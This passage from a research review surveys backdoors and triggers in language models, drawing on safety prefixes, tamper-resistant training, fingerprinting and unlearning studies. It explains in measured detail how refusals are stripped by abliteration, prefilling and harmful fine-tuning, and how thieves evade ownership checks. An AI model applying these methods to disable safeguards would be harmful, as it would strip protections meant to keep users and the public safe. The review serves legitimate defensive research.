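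The huge number of possible keys is also weaker protection than it appears. An attacker who could tell whether a single swap was right would not have to try them all. The keyed arrangement handles both ordinary English and the private task well, so the attacker could score a guess using only public text. Whether this works depends on whether the score improves gradually as more swaps become correct. The developers tested partial keys only on recall of the private facts. They list a structured search for the key among the attacks they did not try, and they offer no cryptographic proof.

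All the attacks targeted the 180-million-parameter model. Nobody has reported an attack on the 650-million-parameter model, which is still less than a tenth the size of the models that Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may leak in new ways, and that Spanish and invented biographies are only stand-ins for dangerous capabilities.

A developer could also keep the private ability out of the released weights by training it into a separate adapter and giving that only to approved users. An adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement did. The key is much smaller, though. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would take up 266 kilobytes and the adapter 1.9 gigabytes. The keyed design also leaves everything in one public file that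 researchers can study. For secrecy alone, the adapter is safer, because the public weights contain nothing for an attacker to unlock. An approved user could leak either the key or the adapter, and the developer could not then withdraw it, because anyone could apply it to weights they had already downloaded.

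## Can users remove a provider's safety trigger or built-in refusals?

A provider can use a trigger to keep a model's refusals working after a customer fine-tunes it. In tests this worked well, but only while the model stayed on the provider's servers, where the provider writes part of every prompt. Someone who holds the weights can leave the trigger out. They can also remove the model's ordinary refusals, and the training methods meant to prevent this have mostly failed when outsiders tested them.

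### A secret prefix in the customer's data

Fine-tuning can undo refusals very cheaply. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, cite an experiment on OpenAI's fine-tuning service in which ten harmful examples, each used five times, were enough. The training cost less than 20 US cents. A provider can respond by mixing safety examples (harmful requests with refusals as answers) into the customer's data, but it normally needs a lot of them. BackdoorAlign, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, gets by with very few because it makes refusal the payload of a backdoor:

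1. The provider picks a secret prefix of 150 random tokens.
2. It adds 11 safety examples to the customer's data, each with the prefix in front of the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message).
3. It trains the model on the combined data and leaves the customer's own examples unchanged.
4. Whenever the customer uses the finished model, the provider's server puts the prefix in front of the prompt.

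The customer's harmful examples may even help the provider's trigger work, because they show the model how to behave when the prefix is absent. Zhan and colleagues had to build this kind of contrast between behaviour with and without the trigger into their backdoor themselves, but here the customer supplies half of it.

Wang and colleagues attacked two models with 100 harmful examples. They counted a request as answered if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

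| Harmful requests answered | Llama 2, 7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples added | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 prefixed safety examples added | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The prefix works only if the model has learned it. When the researchers added it to the prompts of the Llama model trained on ordinary safety examples, the rate barely moved, from 34.9% to 33.1%. Random tokens also worked better as a prefix than meaningful instructions, which left the rate at 7% to 8%. The choice of safety examples mattered more. The researchers had used one example for each of 11 categories of harm, and the rate rose to 20.7% when they replaced these with examples written by a language model.

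In a more realistic case, a customer would upload mostly ordinary data. After training on 1,000 examples of summarising conversations and 100 harmful examples, the unprotected Llama model answered 72.0% of harmful requests, and the one protected by BackdoorAlign answered 10.6%. A model trained on the summaries alone answered 6.6%, so BackdoorAlign removed most but not all of the attack's effect. Summary quality hardly changed.

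A provider could also inspect the uploaded data and reject harmful examples, but *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks from 2024 and 2025 that get past such moderation, for example by hiding the harmful behaviour behind a backdoor or mixing a small share of harmful data into a harmless set. With BackdoorAlign, the provider can add the safety examples to every customer's training, so it doesn't need to spot bad data. BackdoorAlign also worked against a dataset that had no harmful content but trained the model to take on an obedient role. The main experiments don't cover the harder case of a customer who installs their own trigger, and it isn't obvious which trigger would control the model's response when a prompt contained both.

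### What the prefix depends on

BackdoorAlign assumes that the provider controls both the training and the prompt, and that the customer never learns the prefix. A customer who knew the prefix could upload harmful examples containing it to train the model against the safety trigger directly. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens for the prefix partly because users might guess a meaningful phrase.

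The method gives almost no protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model controls the prompt. The protected Llama model answered 3.6% of harmful requests with the prefix and 26.2% without it. That is still far below 94.9%, because the safety examples also have some effect when the prefix is absent. But someone with the weights could fine-tune the model again on harmful examples without including any safety examples.

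A user who wants to escape a safety trigger only needs to make sure that it doesn't appear in the input, whereas someone cleaning a backdoor doesn't know the trigger and can't be sure that it will never appear.

The safety trigger in *Backdoor4Good* has the same weakness. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an app to evade speed cameras. The model refuses if the trigger is in its system prompt and complies if it isn't.

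A provider could keep some control over a released model if the hardware ran it only with authorisation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes early work on encrypted weights and keys managed by the processor. It calls these ideas promising but says that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the largest models.

### Whether useful triggers survive ordinary training

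A customer may also weaken a provider's trigger by accident while fine-tuning the model. Li and colleagues tested this with four kinds of useful trigger, which switched on refusals, a particular style, a statement of the model's identity, or access to medical answers. They installed these in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on either general instructions or programming data.

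The triggers mostly kept working after further training on general instructions. Training on code weakened some of them, and in certain models the safety trigger was more sensitive to further training than the others. When a trigger failed, the behaviour usually appeared less often with it, rather than starting to appear without it. Li and colleagues found that the triggers lasted best when the later training data left the system prompt alone, and less well when it contained strong system instructions of its own.

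Li and colleagues call this property tamper resistance, but they measured whether triggers survive unrelated training. No one tried to remove a trigger in the main experiments or the appendix. Someone who knew one of these triggers could probably train it away with a few thousand ordinary examples or fewer, as other researchers have done with known backdoors. Li and colleagues want future triggers to withstand accidental overwriting while still allowing deliberate removal under agreed procedures, and they do not present such removal as a failure. Triggers like that would suit a developer that maintains its own product, but they would not stop a hostile user.

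Useful triggers can also interfere with one another. When the researchers installed all four in Google's Gemma model, the access trigger became much less reliable, but all four worked well in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen models.

### Stripping refusals from released models

Ordinary refusals are also trigger-based behaviour. The trigger is a topic, such as weapons or a politically sensitive event, and the payload is the refusal. Because this trigger is not secret, a user who wants to remove the refusals has the same advantages as someone opening a password lock, and the withheld knowledge is usually already in the weights.

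Some people remove a model's built-in refusals for reasons other than causing harm. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, to remove its political censorship. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of harmful fine-tuning on its own open-weight models, cites an "uncensored" version of a smaller model derived from R1.

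*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This shows that removing refusals takes no special expertise, but because the figure counts models, it doesn't show how many people rely on them or for what.

Developers have published little about what their models can do once users remove the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were testing this thoroughly. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make the work burdensome enough to deter people.

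### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to do this is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard would survive it. In simplified form, the developer chooses the weights w to minimise

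> a × (average safety loss of the model after a simulated attack on w) + b × (loss of ordinary ability at w)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The second part also penalises changes in the model's internal activity on harmless text. Gloaguen and colleagues simulated fine-tuning in much the same way, but to make a model turn harmful.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, because calculating exactly how a change in w would alter the result of a whole attack would take too much computation. It calculates the gradient of the safety loss at the attacked weights and uses it to update the original weights.

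In an invented example, a model has a single weight, currently 5, and reliably refuses harmful requests if the weight is at least 6. The simulated attack always lowers the weight by 3, in this case to 2. At 2, a safety loss of (6 − weight)<sup>2</sup> has a gradient of −2 × (6 − 2) = −8. The developer applies this gradient to the original weight with a step size of 0.1, which raises it from 5 to 5.8. Repeating this moves the original weight towards 9, where the attack lowers it only to 6 and the model still refuses reliably. But an attacker who trains for twice as long might lower the weight by 6, from 9 to 3, and a different method might change it in some other way. The second part of the objective also pulls the original weight back towards 5, to protect the model's ordinary abilities.

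The defence's success depended on the choice of safety loss. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues tried making the attacked model as bad as possible at predicting dangerous text. The model learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, which made the attacked model spread its probability over many possible next tokens, worked better, and the defence eventually held for the whole simulated attack.

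The main tests used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while most of the real ones lasted 500. The table shows average accuracy over 24 to 26 attacks. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack |
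|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These are strong results, but TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It protected refusals much less effectively. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Along with this modest gain, the model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

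### How the claims fared in outside tests

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that their defence resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other teams attacked the defences, the best result was resistance to several hundred steps. Developers choose which attacks to test, and they naturally keep improving a defence until it withstands them.

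Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found TAR less reliable against attackers who trained an adapter or used unfamiliar learning rates. Sarah Zhang's MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined the method under varied fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned against relying too heavily on current safeguards of this kind and advised developers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined kinds of attack.

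TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, tests 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters against the same nine ways of tampering, two of which are harmless fine-tuning. For each combination of model and method, a program tries 40 settings and keeps the most damaging. An attack counts only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a knowledge and reasoning test. Without this condition, the search can produce a model that agrees to everything but is of little use. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

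The benchmark scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). Each of the 21 models averaged above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. For 14 of them, that attack was a form of fine-tuning on harmful examples written like jailbreak prompts. Larger models were also vulnerable in a smaller set of tests, where a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93.

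Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 whose developers had added a defence. TAR reduced the worst score the most, by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored about 0.18 on ability before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from the model ignoring the requested answer format. The loss of ability may explain part of the apparent safety, since a weaker model writes less convincing answers. When the researchers applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others.

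The defences were more useful against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With a defence called Booster, tuned for this situation, Qwen3-8B's score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Other combinations improved less. No defence helped much against the full-strength attack, where every score stayed at 0.82 or above. These defences might therefore help a provider whose customers upload mostly harmless data, or a user who weakens the refusals by accident, but they don't stop someone who sets out to remove the refusals.

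TamperBench did not include *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025), which, like TAR, trains the model against a simulated attacker, in two nested rounds of optimisation. The two defences have therefore not been compared under the same search for the best attack.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and similar defences are designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that this focus is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two such methods in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

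One way to get around built-in refusals is abliteration, which edits out the direction in a model's internal activity that is most associated with refusing. NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' method for removing backdoors, uses the same principle but is designed to preserve refusals. Another way is prefilling, in which the user writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. This often skips refusals because they normally come at the very start of an answer.

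Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and another defence, SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. SEAM trains the weights so that the gradient for learning harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers therefore makes it worse at everything else. SEAM compares the gradients by their cosine similarity, as P-Trojan does.

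The table shows the share of harmful requests that the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered before and after abliteration, with one column for each of three standard collections of such requests.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

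SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, because its penalty takes effect only when the attacker follows the gradient for harmful answers, and abliteration doesn't follow any gradient. The persistence theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues also covers only gradient-based changes.

These figures overstate how many requests a single edited model will answer. The researchers produced 96 versions of each model, with edits to different layers at different strengths, and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. But ten versions, chosen by how well they did on a separate set of requests, achieved 85% of the full effect on average, so an attacker would need far fewer than 96. A single chosen version of the SEAM model answered 58% of the requests in BeaverTails and 84% in AdvBench, but only 8% in HarmBench.

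TAR seems to resist abliteration better, but its results are inconsistent. For HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues give 33% in one table and 77% in another for what appears to be the same full search. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 and BeaverTails, TAR let through 83% of requests after abliteration, compared with 26% in the table above. The TAR model also scored 47.4% on a general knowledge test, below the ordinary model's 68.0%.

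Prefilling alone did little on the eight-billion-parameter models, raising the share of BeaverTails requests that the SEAM model answered from 2% to 6%. It helped more on smaller models when combined with abliteration. The three-billion-parameter SEAM model answered 41% of the requests after abliteration alone and 80% with both methods. The researchers used the same opening for every request, so a more careful attacker might do better.

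### Training against the edit

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to the new attack. At each training step, the program finds the layer that would be most damaging to edit and makes that edit in a temporary copy of the model. It then calculates a change that would make harmful answers less likely in the edited copy and applies that change to the original. A second part of the objective protects the original model's ordinary abilities.

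| Harmful requests answered, Llama 3.1, 8B | After fine-tuning attack | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method mainly helps against the attack that its training simulates. ART gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining the methods worked best overall, but one attack still got answers to 43% of requests and the other to 67%. ART can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In a small Gemma model, it raised the refusal rate on a set of such requests from 0% to 11%, although in a Gemma model already trained with TAR, it lowered the rate from 13.5% to 5%.

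Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence which only suppresses harmful answers will remain open to simple attacks, because the knowledge behind those answers is still in the weights. A developer who wants to withhold that knowledge from people who have the weights would have to remove it by unlearning or filter it out of the training data.

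## Can an ownership trigger be stripped from a copied model?

Someone who runs a model can avoid a safety trigger by leaving it out of the prompt. With a fingerprint, the owner supplies the trigger by sending a secret question to a service that may be running a copy. The person running the copy doesn't know the question, so removing the fingerprint from the weights is as hard as removing an unknown backdoor. But they only need to stop the telltale reply from reaching the owner, which has proved easy with most of the schemes researchers have attacked.

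### How an ownership check works

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases of copying from 2024. In one, an anonymous user published an internal model that a company had shared privately for early access. In the other, the developers of Llama3-V built on someone else's open model without crediting it. They withdrew Llama3-V after outsiders used the models' responses to show the connection.

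To prove that a model was copied, its owner can fine-tune the original on secret questions with fixed replies, just as an attacker installs a backdoor. Chain&Hash, a 2024 scheme that later studies often use for comparison, pairs uncommon but natural questions with short replies. It uses a cryptographic function to assign the replies, which makes it harder for someone to claim another person's model by picking questions to fit its answers. The owner asks the suspect service the secret questions and counts how many replies match.

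The owner doesn't need every reply to match. Suppose an unrelated model would give the secret reply to one question in 100 by chance. If the owner asks ten questions, the chance of three or more matches is about one in 9,000.

The idea of an ownership trigger is older than today's language models. *CTCC* (2025), which introduces a newer fingerprint, traces it to earlier work on protecting neural networks, including a 2018 paper by Adi, Baum and colleagues on watermarking networks with backdoors.

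In some schemes, the owner leaves the model unchanged and searches for a strange string of text that makes it, but not unrelated models, give a particular odd answer. ProFLingo, for example, can find a string that makes a model answer that the sun rises in the north. These intrinsic fingerprints have no trained-in trigger for a thief to remove, although further training can still change the model's response.

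### Fine-tuning

Most tests of fingerprints use changes that a thief might make anyway, such as fine-tuning the copy for a new task. In *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the fingerprint is private knowledge instead of fixed replies. The researchers wrote more than 300 short texts about six members of two invented families and trained the model on them 300 times. To check a suspect model, the owner supplies the first half of each text and measures how closely the model's continuation resembles the real second half.

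CTCC uses a contradiction between two messages as its trigger. If a user says they don't like drinking water and later says they drank three bottles of it, the model gives a fixed reply. The table shows how these schemes and two older ones fared when researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three public collections of instructions and conversations.

| Fingerprint score after fine-tuning | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Dolly |
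|---|---|---|---|
| Chain&Hash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProFLingo | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| CTCC | 41% | 91% | 97% |
| KinGuard (different scale) | 69% | 98% | 62% |

KinGuard's score isn't comparable with the others because it is the chance that a randomly chosen private text gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen ordinary text. A model with no fingerprint should score about 50%, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. KinGuard's 62% after training on Dolly is therefore weak evidence of ownership, even though the fingerprint nominally survived. CTCC's 41% is much stronger evidence, because unmarked models never gave its secret reply in the researchers' tests. KinGuard did better on a Qwen model, where it scored 92% to 100% after fine-tuning.

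Xu and colleagues say KinGuard consistently outperforms ProFLingo, but in their results ProFLingo has the higher figure on two of the three collections. The different scales make either ranking doubtful. CTCC is not an independent check on KinGuard, because both papers come from Zhejiang University and GenTel.io and give identical figures for Chain&Hash and ProFLingo on Llama 2.

*ImF* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), from a group at China Agricultural University, reports very different results for Chain&Hash. All of the fingerprint's replies survived when the group fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on Alpaca, but survival ranged from 10% to 100% across 15 models. The group had installed the fingerprint by adjusting all the weights, which may explain part of the disagreement. The group's own scheme, also called ImF, hides ownership information in a natural-looking answer to a related question,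 and 70% to 100% of its replies survived.

### Merging and pruning

A thief can also merge the copy with another model by averaging their weights. In *EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the Agricultural University group merged fingerprinted models with clean versions of the same models. The EditMF method edits invented facts into the weights, such as the name of the hero of a nonexistent novel. The table gives averages over six models.

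| Secret replies that survived merging | 90% marked, 10% clean | Half and half |
|---|---|---|
| Chain&Hash, installed with an adapter | 13% | 0% |
| Chain&Hash, installed in all the weights | 98% | 70% |
| ImF, installed with an adapter | 10% | 5% |
| ImF, installed in all the weights | 100% | 100% |
| EditMF | 87% | 0% |

How the fingerprint was installed mattered more than whether it was Chain&Hash or ImF. The adapter version of Chain&Hash initially worked on only 37% of questions, which exaggerates the effect of the installation method, but the adapter version of ImF initially worked on 85%. A study can therefore make a competitor's fingerprint look fragile by installing it with a small adapter.

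Installing a fingerprint in all the weights reduced average accuracy on ten tests of ability from 58.6% to 52.1% with Chain&Hash and 49.9% with ImF. EditMF left accuracy unchanged, but its fingerprint didn't survive an equal merge with a clean version of the model, which a thief may not have. When Xu and colleagues instead merged their marked Llama 2 with a mathematics model from the same family, KinGuard's score stayed near 100%.

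Pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it, gives yet another ranking. *CTCC* tested this by removing 20% of Llama 2 with a method that estimates which parts matter least. Chain&Hash still gave 70% of its secret replies, the paper's own fingerprint gave 65%, and ProFLingo gave only 2%. In the same paper, fine-tuning had erased Chain&Hash and left most of ProFLingo intact, so durability against one change is a poor guide to durability against another. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory did little harm to the installed fingerprints in these tests, or to those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026).

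### A thief who adapts to the scheme

Nasery and colleagues asked what a thief could do if they knew how a scheme makes its fingerprints but not the owner's secret random choices. The thief has the model's full weights and sells access to the copy, while the owner can only send it questions and read the replies. The thief must keep the service useful. They also have no other model of the same quality, since with one they would have little reason to steal.

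The researchers found four weaknesses:

- **Exact replies.** The owner looks for a particular wording, so a thief can defeat the check by steering the model away from its most likely words.
- **Overconfidence.** A model that has memorised a secret reply is unusually certain of it, so the thief can interfere only when that certainty appears and leave most other answers alone.
- **Unnatural questions.** Strings found by automated search look nothing like real users' messages, and a small language model can filter them out.
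- **Shared patterns.** If all the secret replies have a statistical habit in common, it can leak into ordinary answers, where the thief can learn it and suppress it.

They attacked ten schemes, using models with about one to eight billion parameters. The last column gives the evasion rate, which is the share of ownership checks that fail. The paper calls this the attack success rate (ASR).

| Scheme | What the owner does | Evasion |
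|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain&Hash, Perinucleus, ImF | Trains in questions and replies | 100% |
| FPEdit | Edits short phrases into the weights | 100% |
| EditMF | Edits invented facts into the weights | 94% |
| MergePrint | Searches for strange questions, then trains in the replies | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermark | Trains in a statistical habit | 65% |
| ProFLingo, RoFL | Searches for strange questions and changes nothing | 100% |

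ProFLingo and RoFL, in the last row, are the only two schemes that install nothing. Filtering worked against them because of the questions they use, so their failure doesn't show whether a trained-in trigger can be removed. MergePrint has the same weakness, even though it also trains the model. Filtering ProFLingo and RoFL barely reduced the service's ability, while suppressing installed replies usually reduced it by about 5%, and by about 10% for FPEdit.

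The evasion rates also depend on how strictly the owner checks replies. If the owner accepts a secret word anywhere in the answer, evasion of Chain&Hash drops to 95% and evasion of FPEdit to about 90%. For EditMF, evasion dropped to about 70% on a Llama model when the researchers also asked each question in several wordings and counted a single correct reply as a match.

A thief can suppress most of the replies that reveal ownership and still lose the dispute. The watermark, for instance, makes a model favour certain words after certain others when it answers questions on one subject, such as health. The owner tests each reply against a threshold that only 1% of unmarked replies should pass. If 65% of the copied model's replies evade the test, 35 of 100 still pass, compared with about one expected by chance. If the replies are roughly independent, that is overwhelming evidence of the watermark.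 Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that asking more questions helps the owner, but warn that the thief could then work out the subject and refuse to answer questions about it.

### Surviving in the weights is not enough

Suppressing the secret reply leaves the trigger in the weights, so it counts as removal only in the sense of intervening while the model runs. But the owner of a stolen model sees only what the service sends back. Tests of fine-tuning, merging and pruning measure whether the model would still give the secret reply if nobody intervened while it ran, but the owner also needs to receive that reply.

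Training a fingerprint more thoroughly makes it more likely to survive later training, as with the stronger backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, but it can also help a thief detect the fingerprint, because the model gives the memorised reply with such certainty. Nasery and colleagues point out that less thorough training doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary fine-tuning then erases the fingerprint more easily. The same certainty might help an operator suppress a backdoor without knowing its trigger, though an attacker's payload doesn't have to be a fixed sentence.

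A thief with several models can suppress the secret replies without looking for signs of memorisation. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran each fingerprinted model alongside two others and mostly kept only the next words that at least two of the three rated as likely. This filtered out the secret reply because the other models had never learned it. Every ownership check failed for Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain&Hash and ImF, and the three models together did at least as well on ordinary tasks as the best of them did alone. Fine-tuning on general instructions had removed none of the fingerprints.

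ImF survived its developers' main attack, which used instructions in the prompt to steer the model away from suspicious replies, but it failed completely against both Fu and colleagues' attack and Nasery and colleagues' attack. However, Fu and colleagues' attack requires the thief to have two other capable models. They used a Llama 3.1 and a Qwen2.5 model with seven to eight billion parameters, and someone who already has both gains little by stealing an older Llama 2 of the same size. Nasery and colleagues exclude such a thief from their threat model for this reason.

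Suppression also doesn't help a thief who publishes the weights, as in the 2024 leak, because the owner can download them, run the model without any filter, and check whether the fingerprint is still there.

### Erasing the fingerprint itself

A thief who wants to pass on a clean copy has to change the weights. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that requires neither the trigger nor the reply. The researchers first trained the model on 300 examples whose answers were unrelated to the questions, to break the memorised connections. They then trained it on 600 normal examples to restore its abilities.

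They tested this on three models, each with seven billion parameters, and three fingerprints: Chain&Hash, UTF and Instructional Fingerprinting. In all nine combinations, the share of secret questions that produced the secret reply fell from 100% to zero and stayed there after the second stage. The remaining damage to the model depended on the fingerprint. Perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better, ended below its starting point on all three models with Chain&Hash and UTF, but above it with Instructional Fingerprinting. With Instructional Fingerprinting on Llama 2, it rose from 4.8 to 17.3 in the first stage and ended at 7.3.

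These results show that the secret questions stopped working. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether a little retraining would restore the replies faster than it would teach them to a model that never had them, so some trace may remain. Fu and colleagues found that this method prevented 90% to 100% of secret replies but needed different training settings for each scheme. A thief who doesn't know the fingerprint has no direct way to tell which settings have worked, and may have to either damage the copy or risk leaving the fingerprint in place.

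*CTCC* lists MEraser among the attacks not yet tested. The paper's trigger is a relationship between messages, so MEraser's mismatched questions and answers might disrupt it less than they disrupt a single memorised question, but that is a guess.

### Schemes designed for a hostile host

Nasery and colleagues make four recommendations for future fingerprints:

1. The secret questions should look like those of ordinary users.
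2. The secret replies should not stand out in the probabilities that the model gives to possible words.
3. The check should not depend on the model repeating a memorised text exactly.
4. The fingerprints should be independent of one another, and nobody should be able to discover them by questioning the model.

KinGuard follows the first and third, because its questions are natural stories and its check measures similarity. But a model trained 300 times on the same few hundred texts probably predicts their continuations with very high confidence, which could expose KinGuard to the second weakness. The developers searched for memorised replies and found nothing, but they did not test KinGuard on a service that alters its output.

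Two schemes from September 2026 also move away from exact replies. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's identity over many natural questions, so that no single reply is decisive. The paper reports that the scheme survives fine-tuning, pruning, merging and changes to the input, all of which a thief could do without knowing the scheme. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its answers on one subject in a characteristic way. Its threat model is closer to Nasery and colleagues', since the thief may know the general design and rewrite the replies before the owner sees them. The model assumes that the thief doesn't have the owner's templates or test questions and can't interfere with the check.

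Other designers have gone back to intrinsic fingerprints. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, search for text that makes the owner's model switch from its normal answer on a multiple-choice question to an unlikely one. The owner then counts how often a suspect model makes the same switches. This identified copies and modified versions of four model families with an average score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. They assume that the thief may fine-tune, compress or merge the copy and alter the service's replies, but doesn't know the secret questions in advance. The check also depends on the service answering those questions, and the method finds its text with the same kind of search that made ProFLingo's questions easy to filter.

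*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) provides the most direct test of an adaptive thief. Its fingerprint compares how two models process the same private set of test inputs. The thief knows the whole procedure and fine-tunes the copy for 1,000 steps to make it look unrelated to the original, using their own test inputs. The similarity dropped almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the thief's inputs, but only a little on the owner's private inputs. Stronger attempts on a seven-billion-parameter Falcon model mainly damaged its performance.

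*AttnDiff* (2026), which compares patterns of attention, had a similar result in a smaller trial. A thief who knew 12 of the 60 pairs of test inputs lowered the similarity on those pairs from 0.99 to 0.74, but it stayed at 0.99 on a fresh set. Oddly, thieves who knew more of the pairs lowered it less, to between 0.92 and 0.96 on the pairs they knew, so the 96 training steps may have been too few for a serious attack. The researchers say the trial doesn't show that the method resists unrestricted adaptive attacks.

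Both schemes measure activity inside the suspect model, which an owner can't see through a service that returns only text. They are therefore most useful when the thief has published the weights or a court orders access to them.

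## What does research on machine unlearning add?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or behaviour. Developers use it to delete personal data, copyrighted text or dangerous expertise. Removing a backdoor is also an unlearning task, except that the remover may not know what to remove. If a developer has only suppressed a model's knowledge, a little further training can bring it back, much as a password does in a locked model. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could train in a trigger that serves as the password and brings the "forgotten" answers back.

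In most tests, a few hundred steps of training have restored knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. Two approaches have resisted this better, but one requires training a model from scratch and the other needs most of the computing power that would take.

### Deleting and suppressing

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only for deleting the influence of particular training examples. The standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without those examples:

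> distance(unlearned model, model retrained without the examples) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance and the distance can compare either weights or behaviour. Many methods that go by the name do something else, such as making certain answers less likely, scrambling the model's internal activity on a topic, or teaching it to refuse.

Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission and now has to remove them from it. Their influence remains if the model is still better at mathematics than it would have been without them, even if it no longer reproduces them and so passes a simple test.

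This standard is easier to apply to a backdoor than to knowledge. A model trained without the poisoned examples would ignore the trigger, which is easy to check. But a model retrained without certain documents may still answer some questions about them from what it learned elsewhere, so a lower score on those questions isn't always better.

### The relearning test

Retraining a model on the facts it was supposed to forget may simply teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by holding some of the facts back:

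1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on one part of the facts, T.
4. Test it on the rest, V.

Training on T can't teach the model V, so if its accuracy on V recovers, the information must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger define removal in a similar way. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had successfully unlearned the date should not be predictably different.

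They mainly used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the unwanted facts less likely while training on text to keep. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic in a random direction. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They measured

> recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

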